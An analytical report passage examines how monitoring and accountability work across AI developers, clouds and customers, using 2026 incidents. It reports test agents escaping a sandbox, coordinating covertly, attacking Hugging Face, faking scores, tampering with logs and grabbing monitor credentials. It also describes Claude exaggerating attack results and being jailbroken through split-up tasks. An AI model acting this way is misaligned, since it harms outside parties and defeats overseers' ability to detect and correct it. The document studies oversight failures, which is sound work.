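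The operators told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and broke the attacks into small tasks that seemed harmless out of context. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack.

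Because Anthropic ran the model and the application, it could connect the small tasks to one another and to the accounts behind them. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It credited its own monitoring and mentioned no signal from the companies whose data centres ran Claude. Owning the model and the application seems to have been enough to trace the operation and close the accounts.

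Anthropic could tell much less from its records about what had happened on the targets' systems. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so a success recorded in a transcript might be false, and only the victim could confirm it. Anthropic also could not find out what the same group was doing with other developers' models.

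Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account of the incident. Security researchers complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations use to look for the same intruder.

A year later, the attackers' methods had changed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026 on an operation against about 50 organisations. One AI agent in the operation delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor needs records from more than one session to recognise an operation like that.

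### The thirty-day rule

Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, had come to expect zero data retention, meaning that the AI provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that it would not supply on those terms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that they are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards and let a restricted group use Mythos with some of the safeguards lifted.

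According to its support page *Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from covered models for at least 30 days on every platform that carries them, including other companies' clouds. It then deletes them automatically unless it is investigating a safety matter or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic could keep an exchange for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as a possible violation, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

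Anthropic defended the rule in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, using the same reasoning as the invented example. It wrote that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so analysing each exchange separately and discarding it at once is not enough. It also said that some of the misuse it had found involved stolen enterprise credentials. Requests from a thief with a valid key look ordinary when examined one at a time.

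The argument supports keeping records for some period, but it does not establish how long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic never claimed that detection required 30 days specifically. A patient attacker could spread the work over two months.

Anthropic expected resistance to the policy. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company as admitting that it would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable, telling them that its lawyers were reviewing the terms. Forrester warned buyers that a government might also be able to see records kept for safety monitoring.

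Anthropic says regulated companies generally accepted the security argument. But if Anthropic held their data, they would have to tell all their customers and rewrite contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or drug safety reports. They wanted their own staff, already trained and cleared for the work, to review anything suspicious.

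Competition then made the rule hard to sustain. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not apply the requirement to the latest version of Opus, its next most capable line of models, that OpenAI announced its own form of zero data retention in August, and that Anthropic said less than a month later that it was working on a compromise. OpenAI was also running an early test of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its systems process them. Any safety check would then have to run as software inside the sealed system, and nobody at OpenAI could read what it had examined.

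Competition between model developers reduced how much Anthropic could monitor. A developer without close competitors could probably have kept its rule. More vertical integration would not have removed that pressure, because customers would have had the same reasons to switch to a competitor if Anthropic had owned every data centre it used.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced the compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. More than 100 customers had helped design it, including eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Help Net Security cautioned that these customers were large buyers who had chosen to take part and did not represent the market.

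After Claude answers, the system moves the prompt and output to storage that the customer rents from a cloud company, and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The customer encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them, and must keep them for 30 days. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored records for 15 minutes at a time. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

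When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the file lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the transcripts concerned, but not their text. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts, reads them and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot open the records behind it.

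When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards itself, and all the data stays within its environment. Its staff may not read the conversations either.

| Arrangement for Fable | Who stores prompts and outputs | What scans across requests | Who can read a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic |
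| Temporary zero retention | Nobody has to | Nothing | Nobody, as Anthropic stores none |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, bought from Anthropic | Customer, for 30 days | Anthropic's software | Customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, through Amazon or Google | Customer, for 30 days | Anthropic's software, which the cloud company operates | Customer |

The temporary arrangement is the weakest of these for detection. From September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until the new system was ready, and in November it extended the offer to Fable 5.2. It limited the exemption to customers' own internal business applications and kept the right to withdraw it after misuse. Its classifiers still checked each request as it arrived, but Anthropic had given up correlating these customers' requests, which it had called necessary in June. It would therefore have had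 the most trouble finding misuse that becomes apparent only across several requests.

### What Anthropic cannot find without the text

Suppose the four accounts in the invented example belong to employees of four different companies, and a thief has stolen the credentials for all of them. If each company keeps its own records under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, each scan covers five requests and produces a probability of 0.3 per cent. Unless the software can compare patterns across separate customers' storage, no alarm goes off, so there would be no alerts for Anthropic to compare across the four companies.

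Anthropic also learns less from what it does catch. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will not use the stored information to train its models or classifiers. If an attacker tries a new technique at one bank, the bank's staff may understand it while the classifiers that protect every other customer remain unchanged. Anthropic could still learn about the technique if the bank sends a detailed report.

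That may be a lot to ask when the customer is itself at fault. If a company's agent broke into another firm's database, which is one of the behaviours the scans are meant to detect, the company would hold the only readable record and might face a lawsuit over the break-in. Or the culprit might be an employee with access to the alerts.

Only eligible organisations can choose this arrangement, which reduces the loss. An attacker who opens an ordinary account still leaves records that Anthropic can examine. The difficult cases are stolen business credentials, dishonest insiders and misbehaving agents at large companies.

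In those cases a well-staffed customer, such as a bank, may investigate an alert better than Anthropic could. Its security team knows whether anyone authorised a test of the company's defences and whether an employee was on holiday when her account became active. It can feed Safety Cases into the software it already uses to collect security records, and compare them with its own logs of which files and databases the agent accessed. Those logs come from the action channel, where Anthropic's evidence was weakest in the 2025 campaign.

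A company that doesn't read its alerts gets none of this benefit. Help Net Security told security chiefs that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. It also said Anthropic had not disclosed how much traffic each scan examines at once, so customers could not easily work out what an attacker might hide by spacing out requests. The beta is too recent to show whether customers' knowledge makes up for what Anthropic has lost.

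Anthropic could still cut off a bank whose transcripts it cannot read, because its usage policy and enforcement systems apply to all traffic. But it would base that decision on a category of harm, a list of numbers and whatever the bank chose to report.

### The channel without filters

A company that sells a model through several channels can also accidentally leave a check out of one. Anthropic reported a serious case in 2026. It had deployed classifiers in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where people talk to models to give Anthropic feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

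Anthropic controlled both the channel and the classifiers but did not connect them for eleven months. The cloud companies had no part in this gap. That counts against the idea that a single owner will naturally apply the same protection everywhere. An outside distributor might have asked whether the classifiers were running, or might have assumed that Anthropic had dealt with it.

Anthropic now applies the same retention terms to its most capable models on every platform, but the checks still differ in practice. When the beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened in November, customers could use it through Amazon and Google, but those on Microsoft's cloud had to wait.

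### Suppliers that compete with their customer

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models.

Anthropic could not easily leave its cloud providers. Besides its commitment to Google, it has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts its total spending commitments at about $895.4 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The cloud companies also gain from Claude's success. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that in 2025 they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales that passed through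 them.

These ties affect monitoring as well as price. Under the new safeguards, Amazon operates the scans for Claude on Bedrock, where it also sells its own models. It has a reason to limit false alarms, which customers dislike, but also a reason to avoid hosting a notorious attack. Amazon's staff cannot read the conversations, so its involvement does not add a second reader.

The suppliers have little formal say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon receive these shares. A supplier that objected to a dangerous model would have to rely on its contract, because it could not outvote management.

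Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. As thezvi reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic still has more people in a position to object than SpaceX, where Musk alone holds most of the votes, but all of these people are part of Anthropic's own control structure.

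Renting from several clouds and from SpaceX protects Anthropic against a power cut or a dispute with one provider, but much less against a disruption to chip production. The company told investors that most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, primarily at TSMC, and that it does not expect new factories elsewhere to reduce that risk much in the foreseeable future. An interruption there would affect all its suppliers at once.

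### The suspension of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using the models. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

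Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak might have let people use Fable for cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had tried to restrict, such as finding weaknesses in software. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic apologised to its customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

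CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that there was no other way to comply in time.

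Anthropic could not have used its identity records to sort all its users by nationality in an evening. An account may belong to one person or to a company with thousands of employees, and an email address or payment card does not establish citizenship. Anthropic had even less direct contact with customers who came through Amazon or Google. It would not have known users' nationalities even if it had owned the data centres.

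But Anthropic could stop the models, and did so that same Friday. The shutdown applied to all customers, including those who used Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic needed only control of the model to do this, and an integrated company could hardly have withdrawn its product more completely. This weakens the argument that a developer must own every layer to act in an emergency.

Some of the people who lost access were presumably among those the order was meant to protect. Forrester's list of permitted Mythos 5 users includes the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, through which companies test Anthropic's most advanced models against their own systems. Since Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, these users apparently lost access too. If the jailbreak was as serious as the government feared, Anthropic had to study it without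 its foreign staff, or at least without letting them use the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable already passed some sensitive questions to Opus 4.8, so customers had an obvious, though less capable, substitute. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in three days. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would do far more damage.

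*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the government later lifted the restrictions and that Anthropic brought both models back. Fable 5 was available again by 1 September, when Anthropic included it in the temporary zero-retention arrangement. The suspension therefore lasted less than twelve weeks.

The Commerce Department had acted as a stronger veto point than any cloud supplier has. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Outsiders had trouble judging whether the Commerce Department's order was a reasonable precaution or part of a quarrel, given that history and the lack of a detailed public case about the jailbreak. Anthropic warned investors that something similar could happen again.

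Companies that had bought Claude through two different clouds, so that one could replace the other, found that this gave them no protection, because both depended on the same decision at Anthropic. Karstens said that teams which had planned for any model or supplier to disappear overnight "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. Earlier in 2026 Zapier, which sells automation software, asked 500 American executives what would happen if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. By its count, 47 per cent of their companies would stop functioning properly. The executives were guessing about a hypothetical event, and Zapier stands to gain sales from worried companies, but many of these executives evidently had no second supplier ready.

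## OpenAI and Hugging Face: who noticed the attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that Nvidia has since agreed to buy. Anthropic has to share its records of Claude's activity with cloud companies and customers, but OpenAI did not have that difficulty here. Although it rents its data centres, it trained the models, set the agents' tasks and ran the computers they worked on, so it held more of the relevant records than anyone else. Hugging Face still discovered the attack first. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

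### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. For such tests, OpenAI switches off its usual safeguards against hacking to see what the model could do without them. It relies instead on a sandbox, an isolated computer from which the agent should not be able to reach the internet or other agents.

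The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store that ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product. Agents in separate sandboxes used the same store. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how the agents used the store to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then entered outside services with login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

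Many of these agents were working on tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The main model involved was also a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' conduct. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages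 and files, assigned one another jobs and built on one another's discoveries. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. The unreleased research model produced most of the rest.

The attack did not even help the agents cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted them. But agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the software to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in mainly as a search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scoring software.

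Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and might lack permission. Others declined to take part and called the attack unethical. Anyone at OpenAI who had read these passages as the agents wrote them would have known about the attack while it was happening.

### From the first message to the public reports

Together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the two reports of 26 August give this sequence:

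| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team observes a message and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the software store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | After the store fails, OpenAI discovers the break-in, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
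| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs; agents gain administrator access to part of its own cloud systems |
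| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running at all |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and about ten weeks from the first message.

### The warnings OpenAI did not act on

The team that noticed the agents' messages in May did not trigger a wider response. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know how much the messages mattered. Both pieces of information were inside one company, but they stayed with different people.

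The monitoring tool had flagged unusual probing of the research network, and on 27 June responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board. They still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. They may have thought the activity was innocent, because a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking. But the message board was unauthorised and was not part of the test. The attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away.

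OpenAI responded more forcefully on 5 July. It took the software store offline, removed the credentials that agents had shared and blocked the flaw they had used. The next day it reported the flaw to JFrog, which could then protect other customers. But OpenAI treated the episode as a break-in through faulty software and did not ask what else the agents might try. The new store began running early on 6 July. Within two days, agents had found another way through it to the internet.

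Warning signs had appeared during training. When OpenAI later reviewed the runs that had produced the research model, it found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. Such rewards make a model more likely to repeat the behaviour.

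Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signals. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response but that this is clearer in hindsight. An integrated company may well produce thousands of ambiguous signals a week, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how hard the June warning was to recognise.

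### The monitors that were switched off

OpenAI already had software that could have read the agents' reasoning. In chain-of-thought monitoring, one model checks the text in which another works through a problem before acting. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used such monitors on many of its training runs for leading models and on a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but did not run them on these tests.

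OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what happened in July and was therefore testing them on a case they had been tuned to catch. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test.

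OpenAI gave its own tests less protection than it gives its customers. After the incident, it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also tried a model that reviews risky commands in Codex, which would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had reasons to leave these protections out of a test of raw ability, but without them the main barrier was the sandbox, which depended on a software store that the agents could attack.

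These tests are an example of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company. No customer was using the model, so none could report strange behavior. JFrog had supplied the store's software, but OpenAI hosted it, so JFrog had no logs of its own. If JFrog had hosted the store, it might have asked why one customer's copy was so busy that it failed, or it might have treated the problem as ordinary overload, as suppliers often do.

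The events of 19 July show how one break-in can also endanger the monitoring tools. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at about noon UTC. Less than three hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool. If they had obtained the credentials before the alert, they might have been able to weaken the system that eventually exposed them.

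### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face knew far less than OpenAI about the agents but could see the damage much more clearly. Its security software, which uses a language model to sort unusual events from routine ones, flagged the intrusion when several signals coincided. The attack began on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off the intruders on Monday.

That was faster than OpenAI, but too late to prevent serious damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, thought the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously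 and "wasn't trying to break things".

The harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests. The agents also read some technical records of search queries.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. This was a small correlated failure, because safeguards at separately owned companies blocked the same legitimate work and buying access from a second provider did not help. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can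 download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

Neither company identified OpenAI's agents from public clues alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its evidence. The companies matched their records within a day.

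OpenAI could probably have made the connection on its own, since its agents had discussed Hugging Face at length. Hugging Face had a clue that pointed to OpenAI but did not know what it meant. Hugging Face had fewer records than OpenAI but detected the attack sooner because the attack was damaging its servers. As the victim, it also owned the records at the far end of the action channel, where the effects appear. An AI developer could own every layer of its stack and still lack such records.

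### Telling the people affected

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it obtained evidence that its agents were responsible, and the public the next day. The long delay came earlier, because OpenAI was slow to read its records. On 26 May, agents had used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. If OpenAI had examined its May records promptly, it could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was part of the July attack, but the records would have shown that agents could leave the sandbox and use other people's accounts.

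The attack also involved outsiders other than Hugging Face. The agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own platform. Agents also stored files in a user's account at a service that OpenAI has not named. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later updated its public statement to report limited use of four accounts at outside services. Dubach does not consider such corrections a failure if the company dates them and explains what changed.

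The delay was longer in an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident took place in June 2026, but the AI developer learned of it only in August and told the Australian government in September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. Hugging Face had already expelled its intruders when OpenAI called, but an organisation that has not noticed an intrusion does not know to change its passwords until someone warns it.

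Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying afterwards that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Schneier, a security specialist, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

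No human gave an instruction to attack. That matters in criminal law, which usually depends on intent, but it matters less in deciding who should bear the cost. OpenAI had no customer to blame, and it accepted that the incident should never have happened. This supports the argument that a company which runs everything has trouble shifting responsibility. But Hugging Face had investigated the attack and made it public before OpenAI acknowledged its part. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

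### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more advanced Astra models, the requirement extends to all tool use, including in ordinary internal work. These rules cover the kind of test that went unmonitored in July.

On 27 June, responders had let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

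A response within an hour would probably have been soon enough on 11 July, because about eleven and a half hours passed between agents first extracting internal data from a Hugging Face server and first running commands on one. OpenAI is also building tools that stop a whole category of tests at once, and wants software to end a test if nobody answers a page. That would reduce dependence on tired or distracted staff, but it would interrupt harmless work more often.

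Other changes address shared causes of failure. OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes from using Artifactory and then removed it from them. It says high-risk agents must now work behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let them out. It is adding independent ways to detect attempts to bypass those controls, and it paused some training while it strengthened its systems. These measures suggest that one owner can build safeguards that fail separately. But agents quickly defeated the repairs of 5 and 6 July, which is a reason to want an outsider to test the new measures.

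OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board both review the changes. The committee is independent of management, but it is part of the organisation that controls the company. No outside party has gained the power to refuse a restart.

### What the outside investigators could check

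The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including unedited reasoning. Few outsiders have received such detailed records of a developer's internal failure.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. They revised their findings substantially after each return visit,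 so a single two-day inspection would have produced a noticeably poorer account.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence by making the record show a false result for a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. Wijk and colleagues found only small experiments of this kind, though they could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs that its scoring software or monitors ultimately use. The two findings may concern different logs. Even so, a company that relies entirely on its own records needs a way to verify that its agents have not altered them.

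Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the systems that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed much, but could not rule it out.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation. OpenAI gave the investigators free access to it, worth about $400,000 at OpenAI's prices, but paid them no fee. They warned that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers. Using a model to examine its own transcripts also creates a possible common cause of error, because it might overlook the same things it overlooked when producing them. The investigators could not query the research model that led the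 attack because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The June alert fell within those dates, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Outsiders can therefore check the agents' conduct much better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face can confirm when the attack took place and when OpenAI called, but the public has only OpenAI's account of who saw which warning and why nobody stopped the tests.

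OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They add that they knew harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by the substance. Investigators with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own inquiry.

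### Separate developers, one evaluator

This failure was possible because OpenAI owned both the model and the test, but buying the test from somebody else can create another shared weakness. Incidents at Meta and Google involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for their developers. OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular, and Dubach notes that the company described it as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. These developers compete and have no common owner, but if Irregular sets up its sandbox badly, all of them can be exposed to the same fault.

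It is unclear whether Anthropic belongs in this group. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic attributed its cases to misconfigured tests. That explanation fits a mistake by Anthropic's own staff as well as it fits one by a shared evaluator, so the resemblance alone does not establish that Irregular was involved.

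Suppose that an evaluator has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a serious mistake in its sandbox. If three developers use three unrelated evaluators, the chance that at least one evaluator makes such a mistake in a given year is about 14 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If the developers share one evaluator, the chance of a mistake falls to 5 per cent, and any mistake affects all three developers. Sharing produces fewer bad years, but in those years no unaffected developer is left to notice that its competitors' results look wrong.

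Companies can share a weakness even if they use different evaluators. A developer that runs ExploitGym on its own computers still gets the apparently impossible tasks that encouraged OpenAI's agents to cheat, and any company that uses Artifactory may have the flaws that let those agents escape. But a shared supplier can also fix a problem for all its customers, as JFrog could with Artifactory once OpenAI reported what it had found. Similarly, an evaluator that sees one client's agents escape could warn its other clients, if its contracts allow it.

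## Experiments on whether AI models make the same mistakes

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol had partly produced. An integrated company tends to use its own model to check that model's work every day. One copy writes the code, another reviews it, and a third may grade the reviews. Anthropic, for instance, uses its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. The company's own model is cheap and already has access to confidential material, so the company has little reason to buy a competitor's. But the extra copies add much less protection if they fail on the same cases as the first.

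### Two checks that miss the same cases

Imagine two checks on everything an AI agent does, each of which misses a fraction p of the harmful actions. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one check says nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same actions. The chance that both miss a harmful action is:

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two checks each miss an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, the probability that both miss it is p² + rp(1 − p). The first term is the probability for independent checks, and the second is the increase due to correlation. This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each check has a variance of p(1 − p), and r is the probability that both miss, minus p², divided by that variance.

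If a check misses 5 per cent of harmful actions, it will miss 500 out of 10,000. Adding a second check with the same miss rate would cut that to 25 if the two checks' errors were independent, but only to about 260 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The correlated check is still worth having because it catches nearly half of what the first one misses, but a company that assumed independence would expect about a tenth of the failures it actually gets.

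The company might not find out. If the model that grades the checks has the same blind spot, it records the missed actions as harmless, and the company's estimate of p is too low.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed a broader version of this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as farmers who all plant one crop are exposed to the same disease. Their mathematical model of hiring showed that employers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse decisions as a group, even without a sudden failure and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each of them used before.

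How much harm monoculture does depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

Average error rates can hide whether the same people are harmed repeatedly. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether decision-makers that share components, such as training data, also reject the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect, which was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Other tests involved sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Those results were mixed because the method of adaptation mattered a great deal, so two products built on one model do not necessarily fail alike.

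### Wrong answers on public tests

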